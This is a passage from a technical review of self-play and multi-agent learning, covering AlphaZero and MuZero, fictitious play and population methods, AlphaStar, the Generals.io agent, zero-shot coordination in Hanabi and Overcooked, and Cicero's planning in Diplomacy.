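AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. It predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in draws. It also trained without rotated and reflected copies of positions, because the rules of chess and shogi lack the symmetries of Go. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess engine whose evaluation rules people had written and tuned.

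DeepMind's MuZero (2019) no longer needed the rules to look ahead. It learned a model that turned the current position into an internal state and predicted the next state and reward after each move, then searched within that model. MuZero reached about AlphaZero's level in the three board games and also learned to play Atari video games. The real game still supplied the legal moves at each turn and the results from which MuZero learned.

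MuZero learns the kind of model that Rezende and colleagues showed can be confounded in environments with chance events. Go and chess have no chance events, so MuZero's success in them is weak evidence of how well it would work in environments that have them.

### David Silver's case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, drew a much broader conclusion from these programs. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), he said that AlphaZero showed "the essence of creativity". In April 2025, he and Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, set out the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience, which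 would eventually far exceed the human data behind today's systems. They wanted agents to keep learning for months or years and to use models of the world to predict the results of their actions.

Kahn reported in January 2026 that David Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (*Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. He wants the company to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". He repeated his criticism of language models in an April 2026 WIRED interview, which rustj summarises in *The Shape of the Ask*.

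Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reported in April that Ineffable Intelligence had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established commercial product, and described AlphaZero as the main model for the company's work. In September, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reported that the company had hired veterans of DeepMind and other firms and still planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

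AlphaGo Zero supports one part of Silver's argument, that a learner able to test its own moves need not stop at the level of the people who came before it. But his argument also requires experience to be available and informative in areas where no one can write down exact rules or check who has won. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of Silver's investors, describes a system with no pre-training and no imitation, which learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". In Go, the rules already supplied that world and defined winning. For broader goals, people would have to build the world and choose what to reward, so their mistakes and assumptions could enter the training data even if the agent never saw a human example.

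## Cyclic strategies and training against many opponents, 2017 to 2026

AlphaGo Zero promoted a new network when it won more than 55 percent of its games against the best network so far. This rule works only if a player who beats the current best player is also better against everyone else. Mathematicians call this property transitivity, and not every game has it. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors loses to rock.

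### Rock-paper-scissors and the average of past play

Suppose an agent starts by always choosing rock, and each new version is a best response to the version before it. The versions are then rock, paper, scissors, rock and so on. Each new version beats its predecessor in every round, so training appears to make steady progress. But the fourth version is identical to the first, and every version has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

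In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which a player responds to the average of all past play instead of the latest strategy. The agent in the table below does this against its own history. It begins with rock, then always picks the move that would earn the most against its past moves. If two moves tie, it keeps the current one.

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
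|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 109 | 26% | 33% | 41% | 0.083 |
| 15,151 | 33.3% | 34.0% | 32.7% | 0.007 |

The agent still cycles. After the opening rock, it plays paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. Each run is only three rounds longer than the one before, so successive runs make up a shrinking share of the history, and the overall frequency of each move approaches one third. Halving the exploitability takes about four times as many rounds, so progress is slow.

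Only the average of the agent's policies across rounds approaches the equilibrium. The agent's move in any single round is predictable, so a program that keeps only its newest policy does not benefit from the method.

In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, the players' average strategies under fictitious play always converge to an equilibrium. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that fictitious play also converges in potential games, where a single function rises whenever any player improves their own payoff. These include games in which all players receive the same payoff. Fictitious play is not guaranteed to converge in every game.

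The basic guarantee assumes players can compute an exact best response to their opponent's average strategy. This is easy in a game with three moves, but in a game like Go, a program has to train a neural network to find each response. Fictitious play can tolerate approximate responses, as Lanctot and colleagues point out, but reinforcement learning does not ensure that the response it finds is close to the best one.

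### Splitting a payoff table into two parts

Most games have both a transitive part and a cyclic part. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of the two. In the transitive part, every agent has a rating, and the payoff between two agents is the difference between their ratings. In the cyclic part, every agent's average payoff is zero, so its wins against some agents balance its losses to others.

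Three Go programs provide a small example. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, list results for a version of AlphaGo with a value network, a version with a policy network, and an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version 70 percent of the time, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60 percent of the time. Subtracting one half from each win rate gives this payoff table, read along the rows:

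| | Value version | Policy version | Zen | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value version | 0 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.033 |
| Policy version | −0.20 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.100 |
| Zen | +0.10 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.133 |

The row averages are the ratings. The difference between two ratings gives the transitive part of that pairing, and the cyclic part is whatever remains:

| Pairing | Payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
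|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | +0.20 | −0.067 | +0.267 |
| Policy version against Zen | +0.50 | +0.233 | +0.267 |
| Zen against value version | +0.10 | −0.167 | +0.267 |

The cyclic part is a game of rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 0.267, which is larger than any of the rating differences. The ratings alone predict the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Elo ratings fitted to a larger set of eight Go programs make the same two errors, giving the value version a 41 percent chance of beating the policy version and a 58 percent chance of beating Zen. An extended Elo model, which gives each program two extra numbers to capture cycles, predicts the right favourite in all three pairings.

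Self-play works well when the transitive part of the game dominates. Training against any opponent then moves the learner towards the same best policy, and a copy of itself is a useful opponent because it is never too weak to learn from. When the cyclic part dominates, an agent that improves against one opponent gets worse against another.

The split also depends on which agents are in the table. Adding several copies of Zen would raise the policy version's rating, although its play would be unchanged. The sizes of the wins matter too. Suppose A beats both B and C 51 percent of the time, while B always beats C. There is no cycle, but B has a higher average than A because it wins every game against C. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) proves that the transitive part of the extended Elo model can similarly be wrong about who beats whom, even in a game without cycles.

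### Whether cycles shrink as players improve

Self-play worked very well in chess and Go, which is surprising if cycles are common. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes an explanation. It describes a game as a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at fairly low skill. It narrows towards the worst play and also towards the best, where results depend more on skill than on style.

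"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the wide part of the top, where strategies beat one another in cycles, exists in Go. Each player could use one half of the board to signal one of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ identities by the order in which it places its stones. Both players could then look up the pair of identities in a fixed table that determines who resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, so Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No one trying to win would play this way, so the proof doesn't show how cyclic strong play is.

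The evidence for the narrow top comes from experiments with nine games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board. For most of these games, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents from search programs of varying depth, some of which tried to lose. They found an equilibrium among all the agents, put the agents it used in the top group, and repeated the process with the rest. The groups were largest at middling skill and smaller at both ends. In Colonel Blotto, where players secretly divide a budget among several areas and try to win the most, the groups instead kept growing with skill.

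They also simulated learning with populations of different sizes. At each step, the weakest available agent that beat the current population on average replaced the population's oldest member. Small populations cycled, but nearly all populations above a critical size reached the strongest agents. Searching ahead or imitating experts should reduce the size needed, because the program then starts at a higher skill level, where there are fewer styles to cover.

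These results support the hypothesis for agents that play reasonably and differ mainly in how far they look ahead. They are weaker evidence about opponents trained to defeat a particular strong agent, because the search programs in the sample were not built for that.

### Growing a population of policies

Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced, deals with cycles by keeping old policies and weighting each one. It is an example of the population procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe. The program records the average payoffs between its policies in a table, uses the table to compute a mixture over them, and draws the next policy's training opponents from that mixture.

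The rule for computing the mixture determines the kind of training. Putting all the weight on the newest policy produces the endless cycle in rock-paper-scissors, while equal weights give a form of fictitious play. The mixture can also be an equilibrium of the table. In that case, a program that starts with rock adds paper first. The equilibrium between rock and paper is always to play paper, so the program adds scissors next. With all three moves in the table, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no response can improve on it. The program reaches this exact solution after adding two policies, whereas fictitious play was still slightly off after 15,151 rounds.

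With exact best responses, this version always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but in the worst case it has to add every strategy first. It can also neglect situations that no equilibrium strategy leads to. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the population a minimum weight. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, their method reduced exploitability faster at first than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but the fictitious-play program was less exploitable by the end. Their method won more against fixed, weaker opponents.

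They also measured how much ordinary training overfits to one opponent. They trained pairs of laser tag agents in separate runs, then paired agents from different runs, a test called cross-play. Rewards fell by 34 percent on the smallest map and 72 percent on the largest. A faster approximation of the population method reduced these losses to about 6 and 15 percent.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with population methods in Blotto and a related game, differentiable Lotto. The final self-play agent did much worse than the populations. The best results came from a method that trained each useful agent only against opponents it already beat or tied, which encouraged the agents to specialise. But in Blotto, the full set of agents produced during self-play slightly outperformed two of the three population methods, so part of self-play's weakness in that game came from discarding its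 earlier agents.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Computing a full payoff table takes a lot of computation when a single game lasts most of an hour. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, used a simpler mixture of opponents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it learned without human gameplay data and played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and 20 percent against past versions. The games against past versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because beating its recent self takes only a few strategies.

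Each past version had a quality score that determined how often it was drawn as an opponent. When the current agent beat version i, that version's score fell by η/(N × pᵢ), where η is 0.01, N is the number of past versions and pᵢ is the probability of drawing version i. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for some versions being drawn more often than others, so the expected fall per draw is η/N times the current agent's win rate against that version. Opponents that the agent beat easily gradually dropped out of training, leaving those it still struggled to beat.

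Training against past versions did not remove every weakness in OpenAI Five. Czarnecki and colleagues note that human players found ways to exploit it. Past versions expose an agent only to strategies it has already met, so a strategy that none of them used stays outside the training distribution.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, added agents whose job was to look for such strategies. Players of StarCraft II build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they often have to commit to a plan before they know the opponent's. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2019 that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players. They trained it in a league with three types of agent:

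- Main agents were the ones DeepMind intended to use. They played against themselves and past members of the league, and met the opponents they found hardest most often.
- Main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses. They did not need to play well against anyone else.
- League exploiters trained against the whole league to find strategies that none of its members handled well.

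Once an exploiter found a weakness, a copy of it joined the league, and the main agents had to learn to beat it.

All of AlphaStar's agents started from a network trained to imitate human replays, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discouraged them from moving far from it. Training also rewarded the main agents for following build orders sampled from the replays, which kept them trying strategies they might otherwise have abandoned. Since the replays influenced which strategies the agents tried but league games determined which ones won, this is safer than treating a human player's success as evidence that a move is good. AlphaStar could still neglect strategies that people seldom use.

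Vinyals and colleagues also tested each component's contribution on one map with one pairing of the game's factions. Adding main exploiters made the main agents stronger, and adding league exploiters made them stronger still. Agents trained by plain self-play were rated nearly as high as those trained on a mixture of self-play and past opponents, but they lost more often to their own earlier versions. Agents trained without human data were far weaker, so the league alone was not enough to make AlphaStar strong within the training time allowed.

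### A collapse that self-play results did not show

Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, describes a small case in which an agent got worse at a game while its training results looked healthy. Two agents move around a 10-by-10 grid, painting the squares they cross and permanently locking some. The agent holding more squares after 250 steps wins. The agents had separate networks and learned at the same time, so this was a looser form of self-play than training against an exact copy.

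After 8,000 training games, one agent won 73.5 percent of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but after 12,000 it won only 21.6 percent. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50 percent throughout, because both agents were changing together. Singh calls this competitive overfitting.

Singh describes the result as a Nash equilibrium between two specialised policies. But an equilibrium policy in a symmetric zero-sum game at least breaks even on average against any opponent, so an agent that loses most of its games to random moves cannot be playing an equilibrium of the game in which only wins count. More likely, each agent had serious weaknesses that the other had not learned to exploit. The training reward also included bonuses for painting and locking squares, so the agents were not optimising for wins alone.

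The proposed remedy was to replace the training partner with the random player in 20 percent of games. Over ten training runs with this change, the average win rate against the random player was 77.1 percent, with individual runs ranging from 55.7 to 93.9 percent. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the agents had trained against the same opponent they were tested against. The collapse to 21.6 percent also comes from a single run. The experiment shows that a steady 50 percent win rate in self-play can hide a large decline, but it does not show that adding a random player prepares an agent for skilled opponents it has never met.

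### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io provides a much stronger test against outside opponents. In this online strategy game, players expand across a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general. Players see only their own squares and those next to them, and both move at the same time, which allows bluffing and strategies that beat one another in cycles. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for the game in seven days on four graphics processors.

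The agent trained only against its current self, with one network controlling both sides and no past versions, exploiters or human games. The only reward was for winning or losing. At the start, random play almost never captured a general, so the agent had little to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore placed the two generals close together at first and moved them further apart as the agent improved. They also encouraged unpredictable moves to stop the agent settling too early on a few strategies.

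For play against people, Straka and colleagues used a moving average of the network's weights over about the last 1,000 training updates. After early training, this version was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest network. They suggest that the average retains ways of handling opponents that the latest network no longer meets. The idea resembles Brown's fictitious play, but that method's guarantee doesn't apply because averaging a network's weights is not the same as averaging its strategies.

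Over two months on the public ladder, the agent came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the player the community regards as the best ever 189 games to 67, and the other top-rated player 32 to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier learned agent that had used human replays, extra rewards and a small population of opponents. The one loss was due to a connection failure.

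This shows that a league is not always necessary, even in a game with hidden information. Straka and colleagues cite other recent evidence for this, including a superhuman program for the board game Stratego. But they did not train a league on the same budget, so their results don't show whether more varied opponents would have made the agent even stronger. They also did not train an opponent specifically to beat it. Its ladder record shows how well it does against the strategies people already use, but since 2022 attackers have beaten superhuman Go programs in ways that ordinary opponents had missed.

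## Playing with people and unfamiliar partners, 2017 to 2026

A strong chess program can usually handle weak opponents, but an agent that has to cooperate can do almost perfectly with copies of itself and still fail with every other partner. Researchers call the harder task of cooperating with a partner the agent has never trained with zero-shot coordination.

### Why the zero-sum guarantee fails with partners

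In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent, and the opponent's mistakes can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with games in which both players receive the same payoff, where a partner's mistakes can hurt the agent. In the paper's competitive example, the agent takes the branch that pays 3 points if the opponent plays perfectly, and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative example, it takes the branch that pays 8 if the partner plays perfectly, and gets 1, the worst possible result, when the partner errs.

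Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Both conventions are equilibria and neither is better, but a driver who keeps left will crash into one who keeps right. The choice of equilibrium therefore matters, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium guarantees a player the same minimum expected payoff. In self-play, that choice may depend only on the network's random starting weights.

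### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull the same one, they both receive its payoff, which is 1.0 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

Self-play trains an agent to choose one of the nine levers with a reward of 1.0, since two copies of the agent can always choose the same lever. An agent from a second training run has only a 1 in 9 chance of learning to choose that lever, so agents from separate runs score 1/9 × 1.0 = 0.11 on average.

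The agent cannot discover this weakness by experimenting. Suppose training has settled on lever 4. If the agent tries lever 5, its copy still pulls lever 4 and the payoff is zero. This is a real intervention, and the result is correct for that partner. But lever 4 pays off only because the same policy makes both choices, which is no longer true when the partner isn't a copy.

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes the partner during training. In each game it randomly relabels whatever the rules treat as interchangeable, here the nine equal levers. Ordinary self-play looks for the policy π that maximises J(π, π), the expected score of two copies. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ. If a policy pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise pulls one of the nine, that average is:

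0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

This is 0.11 at q = 0, 0.25 at q = 0.5, and 0.9, its maximum, at q = 1. The agent gives up a tenth of a point to use the only lever it can't confuse with another.

| Training | Lever chosen | Score with a copy | Score with an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | One of the nine | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Other-Play | The 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The scores matched these predictions over 30 training runs of each method. Hu and colleagues also prove that a designer whose partner uses Other-Play can't do better than using it too, as long as the levers have no shared labels. The proof doesn't cover partners who reason differently, and an Other-Play agent paired with an ordinary self-play agent always scores zero.

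Even two Other-Play agents can fail to coordinate. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round lever game where each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. Players who matched in the first round can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan is optimal under Other-Play, but if one player repeats and the other switches, their second choices don't match.

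### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with five colours and ranks from 1 to 5. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to build a stack for each colour in rank order, for a maximum score of 25. They have three lives and lose one each time they play a card out of order. A player can use a turn to give a hint about the colour or rank of the partner's cards. Partners can also agree on extra meanings for hints, such as "play your newest card".

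Self-play agents invent many such agreements. In one pair from separate runs, the first agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second. Since the colours are interchangeable, Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player during training. Hu and colleagues trained 12 networks with each of four methods, then paired each network with others trained by the same method. Two of the methods also trained the network to predict whether its own cards were playable.

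| Training method | Score with its training partner | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they don't predict the large differences in cross-play. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, perhaps because it made the agents rely on the literal meaning of hints.

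Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so good cross-play within one training method doesn't ensure good play with people. The sample is small, but the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons on the same deck and worse in only 3.

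Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which is hard to compute for most environments. It also can't remove conventions that still work after relabelling. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for known symmetries by training a series of agents, each of which learns to play with the one a level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this idea without success. By training all the levels at the same time, Cui and colleagues got competitive results, including when their agents were paired with a program that imitates human play.

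### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues studied cooperation with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The study used five kitchens that pose different problems, including one where the cooks can easily block each other's way and one where each cook can reach only half of what the recipe requires.

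The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split the recordings in two. They trained a model on one half to imitate human players and serve as a training partner. They trained a second model on the other half to stand in for a person during tests. They compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a small population, and agents trained with the first human model.

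Self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves. When paired with the stand-in for a human player, they scored much lower and struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better, although it had not trained with the stand-in either.

The differences were smaller when 60 people played, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant when Carroll and colleagues excluded games in which people did not try to cooperate. With those games included, its advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

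People probably narrowed the gap by adapting to the agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually played as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one and waited there for soup while the person filled the other. Such habits do no harm in self-play because the agent's partner is a copy with the same habits.

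Carroll and colleagues considered whether the human model had helped simply because it behaves more erratically than a trained agent and so led its partner into more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, since population training should also have provided variety and had not helped. But their population had only three agents, which trained together and could end up behaving the same way.

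### Training with varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested how far variety alone could go. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 self-play agents separately, so that they settle on different conventions. Save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to cooperate with all of them.

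Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them. The early versions stand in for beginners, and they proved essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game, with and without them:

| Test partner | With early versions | Without early versions |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

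Training with more partners also helped, though adding partners beyond 32 made little difference. With the human model as test partner, deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 training partners to 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population or with a human model, and people also preferred it as a partner. The co-play agent used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

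This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely, but it does not show that human data is unnecessary. The human model in this comparison came from five recorded games per kitchen, only half of which were used to train the partner. That is about a third of the data Carroll and colleagues used, so a better human model might have closed the gap.

Fictitious co-play also varies only how well partners play and which conventions they follow. The partners all train on the same reward, so their preferences never differ from it, and the agent has no incentive to learn to notice them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which a person prefers to cook tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. The paper proposes including training partners with different preferences,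 even ones that lower the score.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained an agent on a deliberately varied set of conventions and tested it with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people paired with the agent scored higher than the 3.25 average for people paired with an expert human (p = 0.045). Only 2,349 of 5,000 situations from these games clearly matched one of the conventions, so copying a single human convention would have covered only part of how people played.

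### Diplomacy without conversation

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and players seldom make progress alone, so they need allies they can't fully trust. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

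In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate the moves in more than 150,000 human games, then improved it through self-play. Both versions beat the popular programs with hand-written rules.

DORA, a Diplomacy agent that learned without any human games, provided a clearer test of self-play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that it was superhuman in a two-player, zero-sum version of the game. In the full game, an agent trained on human data lost badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA did no better than average against six agents trained on human data. DORA had learned a competent way to play that differed radically from the human one, and each kind of agent did well when most of the players shared its conventions.

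Self-play without human data has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, so having more than two players is not enough to make self-play fail. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, suggest that self-play succeeded in poker because players have few opportunities to cooperate.

To keep an agent compatible with people, researchers at Meta developed a planning method called piKL. It starts from an anchor policy τ, a model trained to imitate people, and looks for a policy π that maximises:

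expected value of π − λ × KL(π‖τ)

The KL divergence measures how far π departs from τ and is zero when the two are the same. The number λ sets the penalty for departing. If Q(a) is the expected value of action a, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). A large λ keeps the policy close to human habits, while a small λ lets it choose the action with the highest value. The program repeats this calculation for every player against the others' latest policies and averages the results over the rounds, much as in fictitious play.

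*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that planning of this kind predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much better. The paper introduced a version that draws λ from a range of values, and Meta used this version in an agent called Diplodocus. Diplodocus still found new ideas while staying close to human play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on its successor, Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus often chose strategies that experienced players avoid. For example, it played Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets.

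### Language that drifts away from English

Arbitrary conventions are a much worse problem in conversation. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues trained agents to negotiate in English by imitating human dialogues. The agents negotiated much better after further training that rewarded them for achieving their goals rather than for predicting what people would say. But Bakhtin and colleagues cite this work as one of two cases in which self-play produced language that nobody could interpret, even though the agents succeeded at their task.

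The reward in such training depends only on the deal. Two agents that drift into a private code can still agree on who gets what, so the reward does not favour English. Training with varied partners is unlikely to fix this, because there are too many possible codes. Even ten words can be matched one-to-one with ten meanings in more than 3.6 million ways. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, argue for this reason that training partners cannot be diverse enough to cover language. An agent that has to talk to people therefore needs some human data.

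### Cicero and the unit in Paris

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy, including private negotiations. Its language model learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. A separate planning program chooses which moves to make and which moves the language model should discuss.

Training on human messages keeps Cicero's English intelligible but also introduces a misleading correlation. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that a model trained only to imitate "may learn spurious correlations between dialogue and actions". Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of a player who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the human games, players send such messages only after a real agreement, and the unit then usually moves. An agent that imitates those games may therefore move its unit out of Paris even if it never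 agreed to and the move is a blunder.

The agreement causes both the message and the move, so it is a confounder like the winning combination behind the grandmasters' queen sacrifices. Unlike that combination, the agreement is often recorded in the earlier conversation, which the model can read. But the message and the agreement occur together so regularly that the model can predict moves well without checking whether there was an agreement. When an opponent lies, the message occurs without the agreement.

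Cicero uses piKL to weigh what the imitation model predicts against what the move would lead to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the message makes the imitation model 90 percent sure that the unit will leave. Leaving gives an expected 10 percent of the final score and staying gives 20 percent. With λ = 0.1, the two options have these weights:

leave: 0.9 × exp(0.10/0.1) = 2.45

stay: 0.1 × exp(0.20/0.1) = 0.74

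The unit then leaves with probability 2.45/(2.45 + 0.74), or 77 percent. With λ = 0.02, it stays with probability 94 percent. Cicero uses a λ of only 0.003 to choose its own move, so in this example the message could change its decision only if the two options differed by less than about 0.7 percentage points of the score. It uses larger values to predict other players, because what they say is useful evidence of what they will do.

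Planning leaves the false correlation in the imitation model but adds a separate estimate of what happens if the unit leaves, regardless of who claimed there was an agreement. This estimate can outweigh the imitation model's prediction, so the protection depends on the accuracy of the value function. Cicero learned that function through self-play without conversation, using piKL to stay close to human play. Simulating the negotiations would have taken too much computation, and the human moves already reflected the effects of talking.

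Lies also made it harder to teach the language model to write messages that match a plan. Players often lie or change their minds, so the moves that a message's sender and recipient went on to make are an unreliable label for it. Bakhtin and colleagues instead labelled each human message with the moves that a second model predicted, having trained that model only on conversations that seemed truthful. In a small test, 97 percent of these labels matched the content of the message, compared with 77 percent for a simpler method.

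Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know which player was a program. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for the people, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. This is strong evidence that its moves were compatible with human play. It is weaker evidence that Cicero negotiated well, because turns lasted only five minutes, which left little time for long discussions.

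In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) assessed Cicero's strategy and communication separately. They ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently won more than the human players but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. They concluded that it relied on strategy rather than communication.

### New partners in new places, 2025 and 2026

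Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because narrow habits would no longer work. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, note that later researchers tried this and found that it helped with both unfamiliar people and unfamiliar environments. Their method also varies the partners. They report that it performed best among the methods they compared when both the partner and the environment were new. Their agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, and its internal representation contains information about how skilled its partner is.

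Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, block some of the game's states during training. This exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner behaviour without building new environments or a large pool of partners. They report better coordination on several benchmarks, including with people.

The lever game excludes shared labels by design, but people often coordinate using features that stand out to everyone. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) reward agents for attending to the same conspicuous objects. This improved coordination with unknown partners and can be combined with methods like Other-Play. Agents can also learn about a partner during the game. *CooT* (2025) tested this approach in Overcooked with people who played with seven different agents in each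 of three kitchens.

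## Learning from experts who knew more than the record shows, 2019 to 2024

Cicero could compare what people usually do with a separate estimate of each move's consequences. A program that only imitates people has no such estimate, and if those people acted on information it never receives, it can make errors that more data won't fix. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem for sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as language models do. A sequence model trained on records of an expert can act by predicting the expert's next action and taking it.

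### The prize and the frog

In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The record includes which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Let θ be the number of the box with the prize and a the number of the box that someone opens. A model that sees the expert open box 1 can infer where the prize is:

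P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

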